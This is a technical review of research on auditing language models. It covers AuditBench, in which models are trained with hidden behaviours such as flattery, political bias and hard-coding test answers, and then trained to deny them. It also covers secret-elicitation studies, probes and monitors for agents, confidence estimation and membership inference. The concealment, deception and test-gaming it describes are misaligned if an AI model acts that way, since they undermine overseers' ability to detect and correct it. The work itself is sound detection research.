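For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses, and succeeds if one of them describes the planted behaviour. The experimenters ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

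By default, the agent can only set a system prompt, send messages and continue conversations. In the other 12 configurations, it has one extra tool. Several of these tools lowered the success rate, although the inclusion argument implies that none should, since an agent could ignore its extra tool and do everything the default agent does.

The default agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three black-box tools gave it new ways to get text out of the model: prefilling, raw text completion and user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message.

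These tools made almost no difference on their own, with success rates of 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. The experimenters then added scaffolding, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once. The success rate rose to 51.6 per cent with prefilling, 53.2 per cent with user sampling and 58.0 per cent with text completion.

Five white-box tools did less well. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into features that have short descriptions, such as "AI governance". The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer, to show which words the model would predict at that point. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in plain English. The other two were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess.

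Their value depended on how the experimenters had trained the target. Some targets learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and others from made-up documents that describe it. All the targets then learned not to confess, either by imitating replies that conceal the behaviour or through KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, models trained on documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests before this second stage and in about 2 per cent after KTO.

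| Learned the behaviour from | Learned to hide it by | Average effect of the white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rises from 40.2 to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Almost none; success stays near 34% | Modest gain |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below the default agent | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points below the default agent | At most 2.1 points above the default agent |

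Each row covers 14 models, across which the effects of the white-box tools nearly cancel out. Text completion leads almost entirely because of the models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them, which is what text completion prompts it to do. On the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with plain chat.

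A tool can do harm because the agent has limited time and judgement. Honesty steering lowered the success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads. Summaries from Petri, an automated black-box tester that runs its own conversations with the model, also lowered the rate, to 30.9 per cent. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a wish for self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. The summaries did help with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them.

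In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to interpret it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool that produces good evidence on its own may not help the agent using it.

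The best tool can vary widely between targets. One target criticises attempts to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the easiest version of this target, the default agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of that model and 14 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic and the agent followed up this clue.

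The experiment doesn't give white-box tools an equal chance. An agent with a scaffolded black-box tool can give the tool a hint and get up to 100 new prompts on the topic it suspects. The sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles return results only from 50 fixed, general prompts, so an agent that suspected a bias about AI regulation couldn't read the model's activations while the model discussed that topic. The benchmark also never gives the agent a white-box tool together with a scaffolded black-box one. The results therefore show that some text-based tools beat these white-box tools, but not whether internal access would improve on the best text-based tool.

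### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it, then measured whether various techniques helped a smaller auditor model guess the secret. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The results below are for direct questions, such as "What is the secret word?", which the trained model usually refuses to answer.

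| Name of the task | Secret | Model | Best technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word about which the model gives hints | Gemma 2 9B | White-box: logit lens and sparse autoencoders |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, which the model obeys | Llama 3.3 70B | Black-box: prefilling and user sampling, over 90% |
| User Gender | The user's gender, which affects the model's advice | Gemma 2 9B | Black-box: prefilling and user sampling, over 90% |

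For Taboo, the white-box techniques used activations from the markers that open the assistant's turn. If the secret word was "gold", the logit lens listed "gold" and its translations among the likely words, even while the model refused to reveal it. To check that this signal came from the training, Cywiński and colleagues took the same measurements from the original Gemma, and these didn't help the auditor.

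Prefilling did poorly on Taboo for a reason specific to that model. Training had strongly suppressed the secret word in English, so the model avoided it even after an opening that led straight to it. All ten reply openings tested scored zero unless random noise was also added to the activations. Prefilling worked notably better when combined with a request for the word in another language.

White-box techniques were weaker on the other two tasks because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations then contain little trace of the secret. When the experimenters asked ordinary questions instead, the model had to use the secret to reply, and in most settings the white-box techniques clearly improved the auditor's guesses.

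Some of the success of prefilling depends on knowing the answers in advance. On User Gender, where a random guess is right half the time, the experimenters tried ten variations on the opening "Your gender is:", which scored between 44.6 and 88.0 per cent. They used the best one in the main test, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which opening works best. The white-box techniques had the same advantage, since the experimenters tuned them on known secrets too.

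### Text-based tools that an ordinary API refuses

In both studies of planted secrets, most of the winning tools count as black-box because they return only text. Cywiński and colleagues say openly that their definition includes "non-standard affordances", such as completing a half-written user message. AuditBench likewise classes prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box. All of these work on an open-weight model, but many closed APIs accept only complete messages. The best-performing methods in all four experiments therefore need quite different things:

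| Method | Where it did well | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model that reads the conversation | Aletheia's Quest | Read the model's replies |
| The model's verdict on its own conversation | Aletheia's Quest, as part of the white-box entry | Get log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" |
| Prefilling | AuditBench with scaffolding, two of the three secrets | Write the start of the model's reply |
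| User sampling | AuditBench with scaffolding, two of the three secrets | End the prompt inside the user's turn |
| Text completion | AuditBench with scaffolding | Send text without chat markers |
| Probes, logit lens and other white-box tools | FIBS, the Taboo secret, some AuditBench models | Read or change activations |

Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for any prefilled reply, so a customer who wants to audit it can use only the judge in the first row. EleutherAI's black-box detector would work, because the judge can be an open model on the customer's own machine, but none of AuditBench's three best tools would. The customer is in the same position as the default agent, which succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs, so the headline result that black-box tools beat white-box ones doesn't apply to them.

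AuditBench also leaves open how much of the improvement came from the special access. The scaffolded tools helped a great deal, while the three unscaffolded ones didn't help at all, so the supply of varied prompts clearly mattered. But none of the 13 configurations included scaffolding for ordinary chat, in which the second model would write 100 plain questions and return the answers. If that did nearly as well as scaffolded prefilling, the loss of prefill on newer APIs would hardly matter to auditors. The experiment needs only ordinary customer access, and anyone can run it because Sheshadri and colleagues published the models and the agent.

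Compared with the default agent alone, the white-box tools look slightly better than the headline result suggests. Activation oracles and confession steering each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Their advantage was on the targets easiest to audit and disappeared on those trained hardest to conceal, which are probably more like a system that is good at hiding something.

### The case for white-box methods as models grow more capable

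Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that white-box methods have better prospects than text-based ones, even if the two do about equally well today. The strongest text monitors read the agent's chain of thought, so they are useful only as long as it is readable and reflects how the model reached its decision. Developers have several times accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training, which can teach a model to leave things out of it. Models are also getting better at doing difficult tasks without writing out their reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore expect that developers may have to rely on monitors that see only an agent's actions, so they compared their probes with monitors of that kind.

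Another argument for probes is cost. A developer that runs millions of agents may not want to pay for a second large model to read everything they do, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. The tested version adds a short follow-up question at each step but is still far cheaper than a full text monitor. The probes also improved with more training data and on larger models.

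EleutherAI partly agrees, although its own results favoured text. It doubts that anyone can solve lie detection robustly without a model's internals, and asks how a judge could catch a suspect that knows more than the judge does. Fact-checking only works if the judge knows the facts. This is less of a problem for a probe trained on contextual falsehoods, because the correct answer is in the conversation and the examples can be labelled without knowing more than the model.

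EleutherAI suspects that stronger models make better judges, partly because they can tell more accurately what another model knows. Qwen 3.5 27B was very good at judging its own conversations when EleutherAI presented them as another model's, but the same approach failed with Gemma and Nemotron. A more capable investigator agent might also make better use of AuditBench's noisy white-box results, which would strengthen white-box methods even if the tools stayed the same.

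The case for internal access depends mostly on whether probes still work outside the conditions they were trained in. EleutherAI's linear probes often didn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on short, artificial conversations, and the probes still worked on long agent runs and hidden goals, a much harder test than most probes have passed. But only 5.5 per cent of the training conversations contain any reasoning, while the leading closed models reason by default. The agents in the tests were also instructed to pursue their side tasks, and the experimenters had trained the hidden goals into the models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small and easily read part of a model's internals, which could make the hidden goals easier for a probe to detect.

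FIBS is public, and most of its conversations have labels that don't depend on which model is under test. Anthropic's staff could use it to train a probe on Claude, and the lie-detection team could put its follow-up questions to Claude about the same conversations. Adding the team's scores to the probe's would show whether the questions catch anything the probe misses.

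## Whether text alone can replace hidden probabilities

Claude's API returns no log-probabilities, so a customer who wants to know how likely Claude was to give a certain reply has to estimate it from text. Researchers can read the true probabilities from an open-weight model, so they can check an estimation method there before relying on it for a closed model. They have done this mainly to judge how much confidence an answer deserves and to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

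### Ways to measure confidence

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) judge a confidence score by whether it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures, and whether it is calibrated. If it is calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

The simplest score based on log-probabilities is their average over the answer's tokens. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's uncertainty about its answer as 1 − exp(average log P). For another score, P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

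Without log-probabilities, the evaluator can measure how often repeated answers agree, since they should vary more when the model has not learned the answer. The evaluator can also prompt the model for a confidence figure, such as 82 per cent. This takes a single call, but Wang and Zhang warn that the figure may reflect a style of speaking learned in training.

### SelfCheckGPT and borrowed probabilities

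In 2023, GPT-3 was a closed model, but its API still returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, so researchers could compare estimates based on those probabilities with estimates based on text alone. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and graded all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73 per cent contained an error. They then generated 20 more versions of each passage and scored every original sentence by how well those versions supported it.

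They also tried borrowing probabilities from an open model. LLaMA-30B read GPT-3's passages, and its probabilities for GPT-3's words stood in for the real ones. The figures below show how closely each score followed the human grades for whole passages, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

| Basis of the score | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's own probabilities, best of four measures | 0.58 |
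| LLaMA-30B's probabilities, best of four measures | 0.36 |
| The rarest word in each sentence, counted over the 20 samples | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT's verdict on whether each sample supports the sentence | 0.78 |

Borrowing probabilities from open models worked badly. One of the LLaMA measures had a correlation of −0.23, so it tended to rate more accurate passages as less reliable. Probabilities borrowed from two other open models did little better than chance at finding false sentences. Manakul and colleagues suspect that models word things differently, so LLaMA can assign a low probability even to a common word when the passage doesn't read like its own writing. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) still takes this approach, using a separate pair of small Qwen2.5 models to score the answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models gave to mathematics problems.

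The samples did better than GPT-3's own probabilities, but the comparison favours them. The best score used 20 extra passages and a newer model as the judge, while the probabilities came from a single passage. The newer judge explains only a little of the lead. With four samples, the score was 0.73 when GPT-3 judged its own text and 0.76 when ChatGPT judged it. The extra samples matter more, and a method can combine them with probabilities.

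### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers fails when a model words the same answer in different ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a remedy, which is to group the samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to models that return only text. A second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go into the same group c. The semantic entropy is

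SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over the groups. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. With log-probabilities, P(c) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling so that the groups sum to one. Without them, P(c) is just the share of samples in the group.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six replies correctly name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names EGFR. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If all ten replies were worded differently and the evaluator counted wordings instead of meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, even if every reply named the right protein.

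Farquhar and colleagues tested both versions of semantic entropy on five sets of questions, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The version that uses probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.790 at predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a white-box classifier trained on the models' last-layer activations. With ten samples per question, the version that only counts samples performed about as well on these models as the one that uses probabilities.

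The experimenters then used the counting version on GPT-4, which didn't return probabilities at the time. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the experimenters labelled 150 claims from the biographies as true or false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The experimenters then computed the entropy from those three answers and the original claim. The method did better than P(True) and than simply asking GPT-4 to check the claim, although P(True) did slightly better once the most suspect fifth of the claims were removed.

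The experimenters could label the claims without access to GPT-4's internals, so this result doesn't depend on GPT-4 resembling Llama. But the task is different, and the measurement is coarser. Four answers can fall into groups in only five ways, so each question has five possible scores.

Semantic entropy detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model has learned a common misconception, it gives the same wrong answer ten times and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude lies told in pursuit of a reward from the method's scope. The method therefore can't serve as a lie detector on its own, because a model that tells the same lie every time would look perfectly confident.

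### Recent comparisons on the same models

Sampling doesn't always work as well as using probabilities. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions from two collections. A score based on the probabilities at the answer's first token, which takes one run, beat agreement among ten extra samples in five of the six combinations of model and collection, and came within 0.002 of the best method in the other. Stated confidence did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.700. The first-token score's lead over sampling was smaller on the collection with longer and more varied answers, where a single token carries less information about the whole answer.

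There is less evidence from closed models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three scores on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model that returns log-probabilities. On 50 very hard science questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19. But stated confidence best identified the questions the model should decline. Fifty questions are too few to tell which of the three scores is better. On competition mathematics, every score was weak, and the program could read a stated confidence in only three of 50 cases.

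Studies disagree partly because they measure differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which of two signals is better can depend on the measurement procedure, even when the answers stay the same. An evaluator who picks a method on an open model should therefore keep the same prompt and metric when using it on a closed model.

Having the true probabilities doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that GPT-4o's token probabilities were off by about 55 percentage points on average for questions about diagrams. Stated confidence was steadier across tasks on the closed models, particularly GPT-4o-mini, than on open ones such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A researcher who tested stated confidence only on that Qwen model might have rejected a method that works better on GPT-4o-mini.

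Models that reason before answering need repeated runs anyway. For these models, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining stated confidence with agreement across runs gave a higher average AUROC on mathematics than either alone. Wang and Zhang ran 24 text-only methods on four models and similarly found that methods combining several signals did well under most conditions, though no method was best in all of them.

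Another approach predicts correctness directly, without trying to recover the probabilities. It takes less compute because it needs only one pass per answer and no samples. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate model on answers from seven language models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from those seven, and also worked to some extent on thirteen models from eight organisations that were not used in training. Like the judge models in the lie-detection contest, it probably works in part because the same questions tend to be hard for different language models. If so, it would be least useful for a model with much more knowledge than the seven.

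### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a model's developer trained it on a given text. Copyright holders want to know, and so do researchers who suspect that a model has already seen their test questions. The standard test relies on the tendency of models to give higher probabilities to text they have seen. For a text of L tokens, it computes the average log-probability

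LL(x) = (1/L) Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it)

and classes the text as a member if the result is above some threshold. A refinement called ReCaLL computes LL twice, once normally and once after a prefix of texts that the model is known not to have seen. The prefix tends to lower the probability of a member text by more, so the ratio of the two values separates the groups better.

Both tests need the probability of words that someone else wrote, which current closed APIs don't provide. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates it from samples. Its method, WPMIA, gives the model the start of the text, asks for the next word M times, and compares the M replies with the actual next word. It then adds the actual word to the start and repeats until the end of the text.

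Exact matches would often be too rare to count, so a near miss earns partial credit:

credit = exp((similarity − 1)/τ).

Similarity is the cosine between the two words' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. With τ at its usual value of 0.2, an exact match gets a credit of 1, a synonym with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.37, and an unrelated word with a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.02. If ten samples contain three exact matches, four such synonyms and three unrelated words, the average credit is 0.45, although the model produced the right word only 30 per cent of the time. The average is therefore a smoothed score, and it won't converge to the true probability with more samples.

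WPMIA takes the logarithm of each average and averages these over the words to get an estimate of LL. It does so three times: with no prefix (LL₀), after a prefix of seven or ten non-member texts (LLₙ), and after a prefix of as many member texts (LLₘ). The final score is

S = (LLₙ − LLₘ)/LL₀.

All three values are negative, so S is high when the non-member prefix makes the text much less likely than the member prefix does.

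### How close the estimates come

The main tests used 100 samples per word on open models, and ten on a newer benchmark called WikiMIA-25, to save money on the closed APIs. These are the AUROC scores:

| Test texts | Model | WPMIA, text only | Best method with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 words | Average of four older open models | 0.848 | 0.852 |
| MIMIR | Pythia-6.9B (open) | 0.731 | 0.744 |
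| WikiMIA-25 | Pythia-6.9B (open) | 0.890 | 0.961 |
| WikiMIA-25 | Qwen3-8B-Base (open) | 0.659 | 0.910 |
| WikiMIA-25 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 0.663 | Not possible |
| WikiMIA-25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 0.782 | Not possible |
| WikiMIA-25 | GPT-5-Chat (closed) | 0.910 | Not possible |

The top two rows suggest that text can almost replace probabilities, but WPMIA has an advantage in them. Its prefixes include both member and non-member texts, while ReCaLL, the best rival on both sets of Wikipedia texts, uses only non-members. Niu and colleagues don't compare WPMIA with Con-ReCall, a version of ReCaLL that uses both.

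Breaking WPMIA into stages allows a fairer comparison with methods that use true probabilities. On 32-word texts with Pythia-6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI, the sampled estimate of LL scored 0.588 and the true LL scored 0.635. With a non-member prefix added, the estimate scored 0.755, still below the 0.861 of ReCaLL, which uses true probabilities. Adding a member prefix as well raised WPMIA to 0.848. The probability-based scores are identical to those in an earlier paper, so they may come from a slightly different selection of the same texts.

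The Qwen3 row is more worrying for anyone auditing a current model, because Qwen3 is the newest open model in the tests and text alone recovered much less of the signal. Some of the loss may be due to the small number of samples. On Pythia, with 32-word texts from WikiMIA, WPMIA scored 0.845 with 100 samples per word and 0.683 with ten. The tests on closed models also used ten samples per word.

More samples would be expensive. The ten-sample test needed about 240,000 requests per closed model for some 230 short texts, which cost $267 on GPT-5-Chat, $241 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taking 100 samples would cost ten times as much. On a model that always reasons first, testers would also pay for a chain of thought with each one-word sample.

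Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, developed a similar method called SimMIA and tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model. It scored 0.853 with text alone, 0.870 with text plus the API's token boundaries, and 0.937 with log-probabilities. Text alone was enough for a good score on this model, but log-probabilities closed more than half of the gap between that score and a perfect one.

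Results on closed models have also been hard to repeat. Yi and Li reported 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Niu and colleagues got 0.605 on the same benchmark. With about 230 texts, the standard error of such a score is only around 0.04. A change in the model behind the API could explain some of the difference, but SimMIA also fell from 0.749 to 0.630 on Qwen3-8B-Base, whose weights are public and fixed. The choice of texts and prefixes, or some detail of the setup, probably matters more than either paper's figures suggest.

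### Who knows what a closed model has read

Calculating a score like 0.910 on GPT-5-Chat requires a list of texts that OpenAI used in training (members) and a list of texts that it didn't (non-members). Niu and colleagues describe how an auditor can get such lists. The developer can take members from its training data, or plant documents there to test for later. An outsider can be sure of non-members by writing new private documents or using texts published after the model's training ended. For members, an outsider can only choose public texts that developers usually include, such as old Wikipedia articles.

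Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 using the outsider's approach. Its members are Wikipedia texts about events from 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are about events from March to September 2025. The non-members have to be that recent because companies keep replacing old models with ones trained on later data. If a developer's training data ran past March 2025, some supposed non-members were members.

The two groups of texts are more than eight years apart, so the score can also separate them by period. A model trained before 2025 will predict a text about a 2025 election poorly, whether or not it was trained on similar articles. It may predict a text about a 2016 election well because its training data included newspaper coverage of that election, even if the developer left Wikipedia out. The score may therefore show only that the training data covered the period, not that it included the text.

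Results on Pythia provide some evidence that this matters. MIMIR takes its texts from the Pile, the collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, so its members and non-members don't have the same date gap. On Pythia-6.9B, WPMIA scores 0.890 on WikiMIA-25 but 0.655 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, even though it used ten times as many samples on MIMIR. ReCaLL, which uses the true probabilities, drops from 0.961 to 0.652. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the date gap seems the most likely cause.

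The prefixes may make the problem worse. On WikiMIA-25, the member prefix consists of texts about 2015 and 2016, and the non-member prefix consists of texts about 2025. Any language model will predict a text about 2025 more easily after several others about 2025, so the final score could be measuring which prefix the text resembles. In a test on WikiMIA, replacing the encyclopedia prefixes with correctly labelled prefixes of computer code cut WPMIA's score from 0.848 to 0.565, so resemblance matters. Yi and Li also found that SimMIA does better when the prefix is more similar to the text under test.

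If date were the whole explanation, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 would have produced scores as high as GPT-5-Chat's. A good control would be to run the same scoring on a model that had seen neither group of texts, since any separation between the groups there could not come from membership. Neither paper reports such a control, so the closed-model scores are weak evidence that WPMIA can identify individual training texts.

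### Moving from visible to hidden probabilities

Researchers in both fields check an estimate on models with visible probabilities, then use it on models whose probabilities are hidden. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) does this with a method that counts how many phrases of a text reappear in the model's own continuations. The method matched or beat the best white-box attacks on existing benchmarks. When applied to OpenAI's closed models, it gave weaker results on GPT-4o than on older models. The paper takes this as a sign that privacy protection is improving, but GPT-4o could also have memorised just as much, with the method working less well on it.

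Tests on open models usually check the estimated probabilities only indirectly. Niu and colleagues test whether the final score separates members from non-members about as well as a probability-based score does. They don't compare each estimated word probability with the true one, although they could do so on Pythia with almost no extra work. Two scores can have the same AUROC for different reasons. For example, one of them may respond mainly to dates. A direct comparison would show for which words and at what sample size the estimate goes wrong.

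Even after a perfect match on an open model, applying the method to a closed one requires assuming that the samples come from the distribution the evaluator wants to measure. Pythia and Qwen3-8B-Base are base models, which continue a text. The closed models are chat models, so Niu and colleagues instruct them to return only the next word. A chat model's reply to that instruction may differ from the way it would continue the text, and a provider's filters or fixed temperature can shift the reply further. Researchers could measure part of this effect by comparing the base and chat versions of an open model.

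The conversion from text to probability also has to stay the same from the open model to the closed one. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly assumes this. Its method, PETAL, uses an open surrogate model to fit a straight line that predicts true probability from the similarity of a sampled word, then applies that line to the target. If the target spreads its probability over synonyms more than the surrogate does, every estimate will be off, and the error won't be visible in the target's text.

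These assumptions matter less for confidence scores, because anyone can check whether a closed model's answer was correct. An evaluator with a few hundred questions and their answers can test semantic entropy or stated confidence on Claude itself, and needs the open model only to learn what the probabilities would have added. Outsiders can't reliably check whether a text was in a closed model's training data, so the result for membership inference depends almost entirely on the open model.

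The lie-detection team can compare the yes-or-no replies to its follow-up questions with the true log-odds, both on Llama and on a closed model that returns log-probabilities, such as GPT-4.1. If 20 sampled replies work as well as the log-odds on both models, the detector probably loses little on Claude, which doesn't return log-probabilities.

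## Whether results on open-weight models carry over to closed ones

Suppose the lie-detection team reports three findings from Llama 3.1-8B. Its detector has an AUROC of 0.85. The detector beats the simpler method of asking the model whether it lied, which scores 0.75. One sentence in the prompt, an instruction to keep the customer happy, causes most of Llama's lies. A reader might want to apply the detector's score, the ranking of the two methods or the explanation of the lies to Claude.

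On Claude, the detector might score 0.70 and the simpler method 0.60. The ranking would then carry over, but the scores wouldn't. Even if both scores matched exactly, the explanation could fail to carry over. If Llama lies because of the instruction but Claude tells the same lies because of something in its training, deleting the instruction will make Llama honest but won't change Claude's behavior.

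In prompt-search experiments by Diao and colleagues, a ranking found on an open model also held on GPT-3, but GPT-3 dates from 2020. AuditBench and Aletheia's Quest tested only open-weight models, so their rankings may or may not hold on Claude. The most direct evidence about explanations comes from Chlenski and colleagues, who measured how well one model's behaviour predicts another's.

### Two measures of agreement

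The study compared eleven models. Five ran on the researchers' own hardware: Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used the other six through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llamas. They counted all six as closed, although anyone can download the Llamas. As a result, half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs have an open-weight model as the target.

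Their main test removes sentences one at a time from the BoolQ prompts, which the models answer with "true" or "false". Let ℓ(x) be the log-odds of "true" against "false" for a prompt x. The attribution of a sentence i is the change it makes:

aᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i).

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 with the whole passage and 0.60 without its second sentence, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41, so the sentence has an attribution of 0.98. A negative attribution means the sentence made "false" more likely.

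For an open surrogate S and a target T, the two measures are

prediction fidelity = r² between ℓ(x) in S and ℓ(x) in T, over all prompts

attribution fidelity = r² between aᵢ(x) in S and aᵢ(x) in T, over all deleted segments.

Here r² is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight line through the other's accounts for. These are the medians over pairs of models:

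| Test | Pairs | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, one sentence deleted | All 55 | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, one sentence deleted | 30 open-to-closed | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, one word deleted | All 55 | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande (choosing a word for a blank), one sentence deleted | All 55 | 0.224 | 0.152 |

Models that give similar answers often differ in which parts of the prompt produced them, and this difference grows as the parts deleted in testing get smaller. Across seven test settings, agreement on answers (prediction fidelity) was higher than agreement on which parts of the prompt produced them in 360 of 385 comparisons.

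### Floor, ceiling and shared answers

Two models can have similar attributions even if neither responds to the content of a sentence. For example, deleting the question tends to pull any model away from its original answer. To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same pair of model answers. The shuffle removes any link to a segment's wording, yet the median r² was still 0.175. This remaining similarity came from the question. With passage sentences alone, the shuffled median fell to 0.017, while the unshuffled median over all pairs fell only from 0.451 to 0.404, so the models do share a response to content.

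A model whose results vary between runs can't match another model perfectly, so noise limits how closely two models can agree. Over five repeat runs, the open models reproduced their results exactly. The correlation between runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o's attributions and 0.958 for GPT-4.1's, which caps the r² between those two models at the product, 0.913, the lowest cap of any pair. Correcting every pair for noise raises the median r² from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement. Changes to the hosted models mattered more. Gemini returned identical outputs in all five runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with its results from two months earlier.

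Prediction fidelity can make two models look more alike than they are. For example, two models might both give true statements log-odds of around 5 and false ones around −5, each with its own random scatter (a standard deviation of 3). Within either group of statements, the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. But when equal numbers of true and false statements are pooled, the correlation is 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74, and r² is 0.54, even though the models agree only about which statements are true.

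Splitting the BoolQ prompts by their correct answer shows how much this matters:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Attribution fidelity hardly drops, because an attribution is the difference between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt, so any offset between true and false questions cancels. When both models are right, their attributions agree more closely than their confidence does. A team that chose Llama because its factual answers are much like Claude's would therefore know little about whether the two models have similar confidence. The pooled figure is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because it ranks the 55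 pairs almost as attribution fidelity does, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The smallest model was a poor surrogate for all the others. Qwen's 0.5-billion-parameter version gave heavily overlapping log-odds to true and false questions, while the larger models separated them clearly. Inspecting its internals might not have revealed the problem, because it attended to the same words as the larger Qwen models. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.002 of the variation in another's attributions, or 0.199 when only the size of the effect was counted and not its direction. Two models can therefore attend to the same words even when those words push their answers in opposite directions.

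### Prompts on which a surrogate can be trusted

Chlenski and colleagues found that a surrogate with an average of 0.4 was good on some prompts and useless on others, rather than mediocre on all of them. They also found a way to tell these prompts apart using only the open model. They flipped the sign of each attribution where the model had answered "false", so that a high value always means that the sentence supports the model's own answer. A prompt's support is the highest value among its passage sentences, and it is high when the answer depends heavily on one sentence.

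They ranked the BoolQ prompts by support and counted how often the surrogate and a closed target had the same most influential sentence:

| Surrogate | Target | Top third by support | Other prompts | Word overlap, top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-14B | GPT-4o | 82% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 46% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 79% | 42% | 60% |
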